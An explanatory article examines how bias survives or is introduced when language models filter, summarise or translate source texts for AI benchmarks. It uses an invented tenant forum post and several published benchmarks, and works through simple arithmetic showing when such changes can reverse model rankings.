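# Residual bias when language models filter, summarise or translate benchmark data

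## How language models prepare benchmark data, and what bias can remain

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a fixed set of questions or problems, called test items, and a rule for scoring the answers, so that anyone can compare models on the same items. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a broader phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that users and policymakers have little interest in a mathematics score itself. They want to know whether the system can do mathematics, since that determines whether it can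 file taxes or teach children.

Some benchmark builders write test items from scratch, but many start from existing texts, such as forum posts, exam questions, chat logs or the English items of an older benchmark. These texts are the source data, and preprocessing is everything done to them before they become test items. Builders now give much of this work to large language models, the same kind of system that the benchmark will test.

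Residual bias is systematic distortion that remains in the finished items after the builders' safeguards, such as careful prompts and human checks. A larger test will mostly average out random errors, such as a model garbling one item in fifty, but it will not remove the distortion from a model that tones down every complaint, because that pushes all the items the same way.

### Why builders hand the work to models

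Researchers use language models to prepare benchmark data partly to reduce cost. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) notes that manual curation gives good quality but is expensive and hard to scale. According to *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026), building a software benchmark involves finding suitable problems, preparing an environment in which the code runs, establishing the expected outcome, and checking that everything is correct. A forum archive may hold millions of posts, and a model can read them all to find the few hundred a benchmark needs.

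Privacy is another reason to rewrite source text. People who ask strangers for help online did not agree to appear in a public test. In *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) had a model reword every Reddit post they used, then edited the results by hand. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship drawn from real conversations, replaced friends and relatives with roles ("the user's mother") and each location with a comparable one.

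Rewording also reduces overlap with training data. Language models learn from web text, which may well include the forum in question, and a model that has memorised a thread can repeat the best reply without working anything out. Meiklejohn and colleagues also give this as a reason for rewording.

Broad benchmarks that are not machine translations exist for fewer than 30 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, according to *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026). Translating an English test is the quick way to cover more languages, and language models, unlike older translation software, can follow instructions about what a particular test needs.

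Most of these motives require changing the text, for example to hide its author or to prevent models from answering from memory. Benchmark builders therefore cannot avoid bias simply by telling the model to change nothing.

### One post, three steps

Suppose a team wants to test how well models advise tenants. It collects posts from an American housing forum, among them this invented one:

> Hey all. Night nurse here, finally asleep Tuesday when my landlord lets himself in, no notice. Told him to get out and he called me a [ethnic slur]. Now he wants me gone by Friday. I ain't signed nothing since my lease ran out in March. Cousin says people like us never win these so just pack. Do I have to go?

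The team plans to filter the posts, have a model summarise the survivors as short questions, and translate those into Spanish.

**Filtering.** A model reads each post and discards anything hateful, off topic or badly written. This post contains a slur, though only because the tenant is reporting abuse. It also contains "I ain't signed nothing", which is ordinary grammar in several English dialects but an error by the standards of a style guide. Either feature could lead the model to discard the post. If it does, a reviewer who reads only the kept set (the items that remain after filtering) can't tell that the post is missing. If the model keeps the post, the slur and the cousin's remark stay in the data. By removing posts, a filter can change what the collection as a whole is about, even though it adds no text.

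**Summarising.** Say the post survives, and the model returns this:

> A nurse is in a dispute with her landlord, who entered the apartment while she was resting. Her lease expired in March and he has asked her to leave by Friday. Is she required to move out?

This summary is fluent and keeps the expired lease, the deadline and the question, so a quick reader could easily miss what has changed. It omits "no notice", although in many places a landlord must give notice before entering. It also omits the slur, which hinted that the tenant might have a discrimination complaint. An expert who writes the marking guide from this summary will ask for neither point. The summary softens "Wants me gone" to "has asked her to leave" and calls an intrusion a "dispute", which suggests two parties with comparable grievances. It makes the nurse a woman, although the post did not give the nurse's gender.

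Some losses are harmless or intended. Meiklejohn and colleagues deliberately cut greetings such as "Hey guys" and restored context that had been obvious on the original forum, for instance by changing "my account" to "my Discord account". *PersonalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can imitate a particular writer, uses neutral summaries as writing prompts because they remove the author's voice. For the tenancy test, losing the voice may be a fault, because real tenants write like the nurse, and a model that copes only with tidy paragraphs will be less useful to them than its score suggests.

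Search patterns cannot detect an added word like "her", but they can catch some cruder additions, such as an introductory sentence in which the model announces its summary. *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks* (2025) describes using search patterns to remove such text, which sometimes removed too little and sometimes so much that the text became unusable.

Translation can make a guess about gender made in a summary harder to detect. Spanish has a masculine and a feminine word for nurse, *enfermero* and *enfermera*, so a translator working from the original post would have to choose between them and might notice the choice. A translator working from the summary sees "her" and correctly writes *enfermera*. A check of the Spanish against the summary will therefore find no error.

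In a legal question, "lease" and "landlord" have serviceable Spanish equivalents, but the right answer under the rules of one American state may be wrong in Madrid. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that a translated benchmark needs more than fluent text to keep its properties as a test. Translation can also leave a question and its answer options grammatically mismatched. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) traces mismatches in existing translated benchmarks to translating the questions and options separately.

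### Inherited bias, introduced bias and unequal removal

Inherited bias is bias or harmful content in the source data that survives preprocessing. For example, a cousin's remark in the source text that "people like us never win" is inherited bias if it reaches the finished item. The content need not be offensive. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a benchmark that reuses the questions provides little evidence of how models handle larger numbers. Even a perfect translation of the questions would preserve this bias.

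Introduced bias is bias that the preprocessing model adds when it selects or rewords material. The nurse's sex and the two-sided "dispute" are both examples. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), a catalogue of what can go wrong when software researchers use language models in their studies, includes two similar problems: extraction errors that misrepresent the source material, and prompts whose wording changes how the model interprets a concept. The second problem shows that introduced bias depends on the model's instructions as well as the model. The same model might have kept "no notice" if it had been instructed to include every legally relevant fact.

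Unequal removal occurs when preprocessing takes out some people or subjects more often than others. Suppose the forum yields 1,000 posts, 100 of them from tenants who report racist abuse. The filter discards 40 of those 100, but only 45 of the other 900. Of the 915 posts kept, 60 mention such abuse, so the subject's share has dropped from 10% to about 6.6%. This could be classed as introduced bias, since the model's choices caused it, but it deserves its own name because the kept posts alone don't reveal it. Each may be word for word what its author wrote, and the fault appears only when someone compares the kept posts with the discarded ones.

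Residual bias can arise from the scores a filter uses. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) uses the term "differential metric bias" for cases where a scoring function, such as one that rates toxicity, gives different results for different groups even when the texts mean much the same. A filter that applies a cut-off to such a score removes more of one group's posts.

Reducing bias from one route can also increase bias from another. A stricter filter reduces inherited bias by letting less abuse through, but it may well discard more text from people reporting abuse.

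### Bias about people and bias in scores

"Bias" has had two meanings so far. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), following an earlier survey by Gallegos and colleagues, defines social bias as unequal treatment of social groups that arises from historical and structural differences in power, and counts stereotyping as a form of it. Measurement bias means that a test's scores systematically overstate or understate the test-taker's ability. This idea also applies to tests for people. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of a children's intelligence test, starts from the principle that a test should show differences between individuals only where they differ in the attribute it measures.

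Social bias and errors that invalidate a benchmark item can occur separately. An item that describes every nurse as a woman may still be a good test of tenancy law, while a translation that confuses "lease" with "loan" makes the item invalid without misrepresenting any social group.

But social bias can cause measurement bias. Suppose the team also builds a fill-in-the-blank item from the post: "The landlord woke the nurse even though ___ was exhausted." The options are "the landlord" and "the nurse", and a model has to understand the situation to choose correctly. In Spanish, the adjective must agree with its noun. If the translator follows a stereotype and makes the landlord male and the nurse female, the sentence ends in *agotada*, the feminine form, and a model can choose "the nurse" from the grammar alone. Yukhymenko and colleagues warn of this kind of answer leak in several well-known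 benchmarks, and add that a gendered ending can also point to a wrong option.

A filter can also bias benchmark scores by removing more posts on some topics than on others. If it removes most posts about discrimination, a model that can't answer questions about discrimination law loses few points, and its score for tenancy advice is too high.

### Construct validity and measurement invariance

Two concepts from psychology are useful here. A construct is an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) contrasts accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, which researchers can count, with "mathematical reasoning", which they have to infer. Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality its builders say it measures. If an arithmetic test puts its questions in long, difficult paragraphs, a child who adds well but reads slowly will do badly,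 so the test partly measures reading.

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) summarise two threats to validity named by the psychologist Samuel Messick. The first is construct under-representation, where the test leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure, as the tenancy test does once it no longer covers discrimination. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something else, such as the ending of a Spanish adjective. Peh and colleagues also stress that validity applies to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. For example, the summarised nurse item could support the claim that a model knows the rules on expired leases without supporting the claim that it can advise a frightened tenant.

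Two versions of a test have measurement invariance if they measure the same thing, so that their scores can be compared. Suppose a science quiz asks for the freezing point of water in degrees Fahrenheit. An American pupil is more likely to know the number than an Icelandic pupil who understands freezing equally well, because Iceland uses Celsius. Even a flawless Icelandic translation would not fix that. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues that it would be odd to give a real set of American grade-school science questions to Icelandic pupils without adapting them, so it is questionable to use those questions to test models in Icelandic.

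Psychologists usually apply this idea to groups of people. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) apply it to language versions of a benchmark. They check whether each item becomes noticeably harder or easier in translation after allowing for some languages being harder overall, which separates a general drop in scores from trouble with particular items. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) describes the wider problem for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A low score on an Estonian version could reflect weak Estonian, weak knowledge or unfamiliarity with local matters, and the score alone doesn't show which. The idea also applies beyond translation, for example to the nurse's post and its English summary, which are two versions of one item.

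### Two neighbouring problems

Test items sometimes leak into models' training data, which researchers usually call contamination. A model trained on the answers then scores better than its ability warrants. Developers search their training data for copies, but *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the technical report on a set of open models, notes that simple text matching misses paraphrases and translations. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another open model family, describes the same limitation in its own search. Residual bias is a separate problem that lies in the items themselves, so a test that has never leaked can still be badly biased. Rewording items to avoid memorisation can also introduce bias if a model does the rewording.

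The other related problem is bias in grading. When answers are free text, builders often have a language model mark them (LLM-as-a-judge). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check such graders for bias. Grading happens after the tested model has answered, while preprocessing happens before that model sees the question, so the remedies differ. If the grader is unfair, people can mark the same answers again, but they cannot give credit for spotting the missing notice if the preprocessed item never mentioned it. One model may do both jobs, and *AutoCodeBench* (2025) acknowledges a known tendency of models to favour their own output, which could matter at either stage.

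### The question

Nearly any preprocessing alters the source data, but the alterations make a benchmark misleading only if they change the conclusions people draw from it.

Whether a remaining bias matters depends on the conclusion drawn from the scores. If the summaries make every tenancy item easier by the same amount for every model, the claim that a model "answers 90% of tenants' questions correctly" is false, but the claim that it does better than another model still holds. If the feminine ending helps only those models that handle Spanish grammar well, the order of the models may change, and so may any comparison between the Spanish and English scores. If no model's answer depends on whether the nurse is a man or a woman, the invented "her" doesn't change any score, though the benchmark's builder might still want to remove it.

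## What benchmark builders report about their own pipelines

The builders' own paper is usually the fullest record of how a benchmark was made. Its methods section describes the steps a model carried out, and its limitations section describes the risks the builders noticed. To measure the remaining bias, the builders must also compare the finished items with a reference, such as the original texts, the discarded texts or a version prepared by people.

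### Verdicts on one text, answers to another

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined whether models' moral judgements match the spread of human opinion. They built their Moral Dilemma Dataset from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers judge whether the poster behaved badly. They collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, along with 684,360 replies. They kept only replies that plainly cleared or blamed the poster, and relabelled these verdicts "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

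GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then briefly retold each post, keeping the main events but dropping the forum's slang and format. The team asked the same model three times whether each retelling seemed to come from r/AmITheAsshole, and discarded any that it flagged even once. This left 7.2% of the retellings, or 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts.

The builders had good reasons to reword the posts. Models train on a great deal of Reddit, including this forum, so a model could have agreed closely with people on the raw posts just by remembering the forum's verdicts. The rewording also protects the posters' privacy, since the team releases only the retellings.

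The commenters judged the original posts, while the tested models read the retellings, so any detail lost in the retelling could have influenced the commenters but not the models. In one published example, a 16-year-old cashier breaks a rule on her first shift. Her 20-year-old sister, who is also her supervisor, writes her up, and their parents take the cashier's side. The commenters knew which family member was asking to be judged, but the retelling puts everyone in the third person and leaves this out. In the test prompt, models are asked whether "the main actor's behavior" is acceptable, so a model might condemn the supervisor and have its answer compared with a verdict on the cashier.

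In another retelling, a husband's "verbal abuse" leaves his injured wife "physically unsafe and emotionally drained". That wording nearly decides who is at fault, and readers can't tell whether it came from the wife or from GPT-4o-mini.

This matters for the main finding that models match people when commenters agree and diverge when they don't. For the GPT models, the share of "acceptable" answers differed from the human share by about 25 percentage points on average, and by 34 points on the most divisive dilemmas. Judgments of divisive cases may well depend on small details, so rewording could account for some of that gap. Russo and colleagues do not report how the models judge the original posts, so the size of this effect is unknown. Their limitations section discusses the forum's unrepresentative users but not the rewording.

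One of their results suggests that lost detail is only part of the explanation. When the team prompted models with moral values that commenters had cited on similar topics, the average gap fell to 8 points, from 22 for all the models pooled. The retellings were the same, so the models got much closer to the human verdicts without the missing details. But the method may work partly by making the answers more varied, which would help on divisive cases regardless of what the text contained.

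A team can avoid the mismatch by creating the label together with the new text. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined whether questionnaires designed for people predict how models behave. They needed dilemmas about authority and purity, so they searched two Reddit advice forums for the 50 posts closest in meaning to each relevant questionnaire statement. GPT-4o condensed these posts into dilemmas of a few sentences and, in the same reply, produced an action and a label for whether that action upheld the value in question. One author then removed unsuitable results, leaving 60 dilemmas on authority and 44 on purity.

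Here the label does describe the text that the tested models read. The weak point is the instruction, which Jung and colleagues print in full. They tell GPT-4o in advance that the post is related to authority, which could lead it to turn a messy story about an office friendship into a question of obedience. The effect would be limited, since these 104 dilemmas make up less than half of the 227 in the morality test, and the tests of sexism and racism don't use them.

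Another solution is to give people and models the same shortened text. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compares the morals that people and models draw from stories from different cultures, gave summaries to both. This makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot restore what the summaries left out. The paper acknowledges that the summaries may have caused some of the cultural flattening it observed.

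### What the filters discarded

The forum-recognition filter in the Moral Dilemma Dataset is strict. A retelling that GPT-4o-mini flags half the time has a one in eight chance of passing all three checks. The filter also selects for stories unlike the forum's usual ones. If the model associates the forum with wedding quarrels, for instance, the filter will remove most wedding quarrels, including those the model has never seen. Russo and colleagues had labelled every post by topic, so they could have compared the kept posts with the discarded ones, but they report no such comparison.

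The team reports sorting the kept dilemmas into five equally wide bands by how much commenters agreed, and each band holds either 323 or 324 dilemmas. A filter that ignored agreement would be very unlikely to produce such nearly equal counts. Either the team balanced the set in a step it does not describe, or the bands are not equally wide.

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, disclose much more about their filtering. Their benchmark tests whether models lean to one side when users ask for help writing about political issues. The team took 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of real chats and cut them to about 408,000 with simple rules, such as dropping prompts that mention programming languages. GPT-4 then picked out 32,100 as related to politics. To choose this filter, the team had two people label 1,000 random prompts and tried two models with five instructions.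 The best combination agreed with the human labels 94.7% of the time.

The annotators marked 155 of the 1,000 prompts as relevant or borderline, and the team counted both groups as relevant when it scored the filter. At that rate, about 63,000 of the 408,000 prompts should have passed. GPT-4 passed 32,100, so it seems to have lost roughly half of the relevant prompts. High accuracy can hide such losses, because most prompts were irrelevant and correctly rejecting them raises the score. Even so, the filter's measured accuracy does not quite fit with a loss this large, and Röttger and colleagues do not discuss the difference. The borderline prompts had a less explicit link to politics. If GPT-4 mostly dropped those, the benchmark leans towards openly political requests.

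After software grouped the remaining prompts by subject, people on the team also removed 39 groups they considered very toxic, such as one made up of anti-LGBTQ sentiments. They kept 25 issues connected with crime or hateful ideology, so the benchmark still covers hatred, but it is less informative about how models respond to the hateful requests that real users make.

No model reworded the selected prompts. Graduate students replaced each specific issue with a blank. They were told to leave spelling and punctuation alone, and one template still asks for a "poeem". The tested models therefore receive the users' own wording, and most of the risk of bias lies in how the prompts were selected.

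Few teams go back and read what a filter threw out. One exception, from outside benchmarking, is *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of security problems that Reddit users discuss in connection with the AI agent system OpenClaw. Two models screened more than 25,000 posts, and the researchers kept the 1,218 that both flagged. They then checked samples of 200 posts for each model and for the two combined, and found no missed security posts.

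That is encouraging, but the samples are small. If half of each sample came from the discarded posts, finding no misses among those 100 posts would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. That would be about 700 of the roughly 24,000 discarded posts, more than half the number kept.

### Who worded the final items

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is unusually exact about which model did what. The benchmark tests how well models understand research papers, using questions drawn from published exchanges between peer reviewers and authors. GPT-4o split each exchange into single comments with their replies. GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 each rewrote these pairs as questions and answers, and GLM-4-Plus filtered out items that nobody could answer from the paper alone.

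For the validation and test sets, human annotators compared the two rewrites without knowing which model had produced which. They chose the better one or wrote their own, and reviewers checked the result. This stage removed a further 8.87% of the items. In the finished sets, 52% of the questions have DeepSeek's wording and 29% have GLM's. People wrote the remaining 19%, as well as 66% of the answers.

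Chen and colleagues argue that this arrangement limits the risk of bias, because the models had only "auxiliary roles" and people supervised the test data. The argument is fairly strong for the answers, since people wrote most of them and a wrong answer key does the most direct damage. It is weaker for the questions, because the models did the splitting, rewriting and filtering, and a model can drop or soften a reviewer's objection at any of these steps. If both models soften the same objection, an annotator may choose the more fluent version. The annotators also worked from pairs that GPT-4o had already split, so they may never have seen comments it left out.

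Another concern is self-bias, the advantage a model has on test data it wrote. Chen and colleagues tested newer GLM and DeepSeek models on questions that earlier versions had worded. Of the six general-purpose models that read the papers as text, GPT-5 came first with 68.2 points out of 100, while DeepSeek scored 56.9 and GLM came last with 53.0. Any self-bias was therefore too small to put either model first, though it may still have added a few points to their scores.

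The Moral Dilemma Dataset gives more reason to suspect bias. GPT-4o-mini reworded and filtered every dilemma and was then one of the models tested. The three OpenAI models came closest to the human verdicts, with gaps of 23 to 25 points, against 29 to 34 for the other individual models. They may be better at this task, or GPT-4o-mini's rewording may favour them. Testing the models on a second version reworded by another company's model would help to separate these explanations.

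Jung and colleagues excluded GPT-4o from their test for this reason, although they used it to grade the answers. Excluding one model may not be enough if models from different developers share tendencies. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models plant errors in research papers to see whether AI reviewers find them. It acknowledges that the planted errors may be the kind that language models detect easily, which would inflate the reviewers' scores.

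A model contributes more of a benchmark item when it starts from less source text. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) started from a list of short actions, such as eating food you dislike. GPT-4 expanded each into a three-sentence dilemma and listed the people affected and the values at stake. The team generated over 50,000 dilemmas, dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, and sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, for a total of 1,360. This is closer to writing a test from scratch than to preprocessing, so its biases are only a loose guide to those in benchmarks that keep most of their source text.

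Chiu and colleagues report that fairness accounts for 35% of their dilemmas when they sort the values by one psychological theory, and truthfulness for more than half when they use Aristotle's list of virtues. They attribute such imbalances to GPT-4's preferences and warn that the dilemmas may also inherit a Western bias from the model.

One benchmark's builders checked whether their dilemmas were realistic by taking 30 posts from r/AmITheAsshole and finding the three most similar dilemmas for each. They judged about half of the resulting 90 pairs to be real matches. They concede that Reddit's users are also mostly Western. The comparison can show that some dilemmas resemble real life, but it is unlikely to detect a bias that Reddit shares.

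The bias may also have spread to another test. Jung and colleagues had GPT-4o reword Reddit posts with five DailyDilemmas items as examples to imitate, so the kind of dilemma GPT-4 writes may have shaped items that came from real people.

### How much the papers disclose

The five papers differ widely in what they allow an outsider to check.

| Paper | Instructions for the preparing model | Model named | Discarded items | Human check of the items |
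|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and colleagues | Not printed | GPT-4o-mini | Overall share only | None reported for the retellings |
| Jung and colleagues | Printed | GPT-4o | Number not given | One author filtered the dilemmas |
| Chiu and colleagues | Printed | GPT-4 | Totals before and after | 90 dilemmas against 30 posts |
| Röttger and colleagues | Printed for the chosen filters | Dated releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Counts by stage and source | 1,000 and 500 labelled prompts |
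| Chen and colleagues | Printed | GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus, DeepSeek-V3 | Share removed in human review | All validation and test items |

Reporting the dated release of a model matters because a name like "GPT-4o" covers several versions, which may filter or reword differently. The size of a human check is weak evidence of how well it works, and experiments are needed to measure that.

The papers discuss harmful content less than accuracy. Chiu and colleagues warn that their dilemmas could be offensive, so they did not recruit outside annotators to validate them. As a result, fewer people checked the dilemmas for offensive content. Chen and colleagues state that RPC-Bench has no harmful or discriminatory content, but the quality control they describe was designed to find low-quality and irrelevant items.

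*Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether models can tell a sound research design from one with a planted flaw, and it uses models both to create and to judge candidate items. Its builders acknowledge that automatic filters and human validation reduce the risk of model errors shaping the benchmark but do not eliminate it. This acknowledgement does not include an estimate of how many items may be affected.

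*ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning built from Wikipedia material, reports that when a topic needs sources Wikipedia lacks, its pipeline produces a loose paraphrase of Wikipedia or no item at all. Users can therefore work out which parts of the syllabus the test is likely to neglect. The paper also warns that each of its two benchmarks has only 100 items, so a five-point difference between two models that score around 90% could be due to chance.

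Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. About 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers accepted fairly light evidence, such as an argument that the design reflected what users want. At least 27% included items chosen because the data were easy to obtain, and 17% used at least some random sampling. Models generated items for 31% of the benchmarks, but the reviewers do not report how many benchmarks had items that a model filtered, reworded or translated.

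The review also used a model filter, GPT-4o-mini, which cut 2,189 candidate papers to 522 before the experts read any. The team had tested it on 50 hand-labelled papers, where it scored 84% on a measure that penalises both missed papers and wrongly kept ones. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have excluded relevant papers without their noticing.

Outside reviewers can sometimes supply an error rate that the benchmark builder's paper lacks. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of the items in a sample from MultiWikiQA-IS, a set of Icelandic reading questions, to be free of errors.

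## When altered data changes the conclusion

Suppose a team could score the same models twice, once on the source data and once on the items that a language model prepared from it. The two scores would rarely match, and a simple equation separates the reasons:

> score on prepared items = score on source items + level shift + model-specific shift + noise

The level shift is the average change across all the tested models. A model-specific shift is the difference between one model's change and that average. Noise is whatever would change if the team repeated the exercise with fresh items and answers.

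The equation adapts one from Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*. They point out that reporting a benchmark's average accuracy relies on an assumption from human testing, that a score equals true ability plus random error that averages out to zero. This assumption fails for language models because the phrasing of a question can shift their scores systematically. These effects might cancel if a benchmark put each question in many natural phrasings. In practice, each question usually has one phrasing, and all the phrasings come from the same people or pipeline, such as a model that rewords the whole benchmark.

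### Two invented models

Suppose a model called Ash correctly answers 78% of the tenancy questions in the tenants' original wording, and a model called Birch answers 74%. Summarising the questions removes clutter and makes them easier, so both models gain six points, to 84% and 80%. Both scores now overstate how well the models answer real tenants' questions, but Ash still leads by four points.

Now suppose that Birch has trouble with slang and Ash doesn't. Tidying the text helps Birch more, so Ash gains three points to reach 81% and Birch gains nine to reach 83%. The average gain is still six points, but model-specific shifts of −3 for Ash and +3 for Birch put the wrong model ahead.

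Subtracting Birch's equation from Ash's cancels the level shift, which appears in both, and leaves Ash's original lead, the difference between the two model-specific shifts, and noise. Ignoring noise, the order reverses when the model-specific shifts favour Birch by more than Ash's original lead. A six-point difference in Birch's favour would reverse a four-point lead, but a three-point difference would not, so small leads are the most easily reversed.

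The equation is only an approximation, because scores cannot go above 100%. Two models at 97% and 93% cannot both gain six points, so a large level shift will narrow the gap between them. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) dropped one grader from their comparison of rankings because it marked 97% of answers unsafe, which left too little room for models to differ. A small level shift can also result from large effects that offset each other, as when a translation gives away some answers and garbles other questions.

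Adding items to a benchmark reduces noise but does not remove model-specific shifts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) derives this for models that grade answers. When one model does all the grading, its leniency towards some of the tested models stays the same however many questions the benchmark has. On MT-Bench, a test of chat models, two graders with 30 questions were as reliable as one grader with 77. The same algebra should apply to a model that rewords all the items, though Anand did not test that case.

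### Why levels fail before rankings

The claim that a model is "80% safe" holds only if the level shift, which affects all models equally, and that model's own shift add up to roughly zero. The claim that Ash is safer than Birch holds as long as their model-specific shifts differ by less than the lead. Any error that reverses their ranking must make at least one of the two scores wrong, but a level shift can make every score wrong without changing the ranking.

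Test theorists have separate measures for changes in ranking and changes in score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains them for language models that rate learners' English. Relative error covers whatever changes the order of the learners, and absolute error also includes whatever moves the whole scale up or down. In Kishore's simulated data, a single rating by one model with one prompt had a reliability of 0.74 for ranking learners and 0.67 for placing them on the scale, where 1 would be perfect. Because the data are simulated, only the direction of the difference can be generalised.

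*SSP-Bench* (2026), a test of safety, security and privacy, uses a panel of models to remove items that are trivially easy or uniformly hard. It also reports a rare experiment on this filtering step, which rebuilt the safety items with a much more cautious panel. Members of the new panel refused 77% of items on average, against 59% for the original panel. The tested models ranked almost the same on both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse).

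That is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on the choice of panel, but it cannot rule out a bias that both panels share. Kishore built such a bias into the simulation by making all the model raters score longer answers higher, and the standard checks of consistency and of agreement with human raters did not detect it.

Most other measurements come from grading. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected answers from 13 open models and marked the same answers with the graders from five safety benchmarks. For one set of prompts, the share marked unsafe ranged from 12% to 97% depending on the grader. Models at the top and bottom of the ranking held their positions more consistently than those in the middle. With the most extreme grader left out, one version of Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine places.

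Khan and Hadfield-Menell also swapped the prompts while keeping the grader fixed, which is closer to what preprocessing does. The standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was then typically about 10 percentage points, compared with about 16 when they swapped graders. Graders disagreed most on the prompts from HarmEval, whose builders had selected them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that this filter favoured toxic wording over requests with a clearly safe or unsafe answer. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since they compared only five prompt sets.

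*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found a similar pattern with six models and 12 wordings of the grader's instructions. The rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.89, and the reversals were among mid-ranked models. But the harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 40 points.

Rankings are not always this robust. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) rescored models on cybersecurity benchmarks with one standard procedure and compared the new rankings with the originals. On two benchmarks, the order changed almost completely. On one of these, one model rose six places and another fell seven, and resampling the questions showed that the changes were unlikely to be due to chance. The stability of rankings therefore needs to be checked in each case.

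### The arithmetic of a filter

When a model rewords or translates an item, researchers can compare the result with the original. A filter deletes items, so they have to calculate its effect differently.

Let W be the share of items that the filter excludes. A model's average score on all the items is a weighted average of its scores on the two parts: (1 − W) times its score on the kept set plus W times its score on the excluded items. This holds for Ash and for Birch, and subtracting one from the other gives the identity that Li (2026) uses in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*:

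> lead on all items = (1 − W) × lead on kept items + W × lead on excluded items

Now call the difference between the two leads the shrinkage, so that a lead of four points on the kept set and one point on the excluded items is a shrinkage of three. Replacing the excluded lead with "kept lead − shrinkage" gives:

> lead on all items = lead on kept items − W × shrinkage

The right-hand side falls below zero once the shrinkage exceeds the kept-set lead divided by W, the excluded share. Li calls this threshold the break-even. Calculating it doesn't require scoring any excluded items.

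In the invented housing forum, the filter discarded 85 of 1,000 posts, so W is 0.085. If Ash leads by 4 points on the kept posts, the break-even is 4 / 0.085, or about 47 points. Birch would have to lead by more than about 43 points (47 − 4) on the discarded posts to lead overall, which is hard to imagine.

The ranking is easier to reverse for tenants who report racist abuse, because the filter discarded 40 of their 100 posts. If Ash also leads by 4 points on the 60 that remain, the break-even is only 10 points, so Birch would overtake Ash with a lead of just over 6 points on the missing 40. The filter could leave the overall ranking unchanged while reversing it for the people whose posts it removed most often.

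If a filter excludes more than half of a benchmark's items, a model's lead on the kept items can't guarantee that it leads on the full benchmark. Even if model Ash answered every kept item correctly and model Birch answered none, Birch would still score higher overall if it answered every excluded item correctly and Ash answered none. Any conclusion about which model scores higher on the full benchmark therefore needs an assumption about the excluded items.

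Such large exclusions are common. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks, mostly for recommending products and completing databases, and could calculate the excluded share for seven. It ranged from 20% to 99.97%, and in six of the seven it was above half. These benchmarks used fixed rules, such as dropping rarely mentioned entries, and no language model. (A filter that uses the answers of models under test can add a penalty for the models that voted.)

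Finding out whether an order really reverses requires measurement. Li could recover the missing material for one of these benchmarks, WN18RR, in which models complete relations between word meanings by ranking candidate answers. About 63% of the candidates were missing for an average question. A model called DistMult led another called ConvE by 0.0057 on the kept candidates, so the break-even change was 0.0090. The actual change was 0.0253, and ConvE led on the full set.

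This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models, and it disappeared under a second common way of scoring the rankings. Li also compared two shortened versions of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, with the larger sets they came from. Scores and gaps changed, but Li established no reversal among 276 pairs in either case. Excluding a large share of the data makes a reversal possible but not necessarily likely.

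### The break-even for the Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues kept 7.2% of their retold Reddit posts, so W, the discarded share, is about 0.928. They report an average gap between model and human verdicts of 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. These figures are averages over dilemmas, so the identity applies. The GPT models lead by 0.03, and dividing this by 0.928 gives a break-even of about 0.032. If the GPT models' lead were more than 3.2 percentage points smaller on the discarded posts than on the kept ones, the Claude models would be closer to human judgment overall.

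The kept posts are such a small share of the total that the Claude models would need an advantage of only about a quarter of a percentage point on the discarded posts to change the conclusion. In the separate figures for each model, the two families differ by up to 0.10, but even then an advantage of 0.8 points would be enough.

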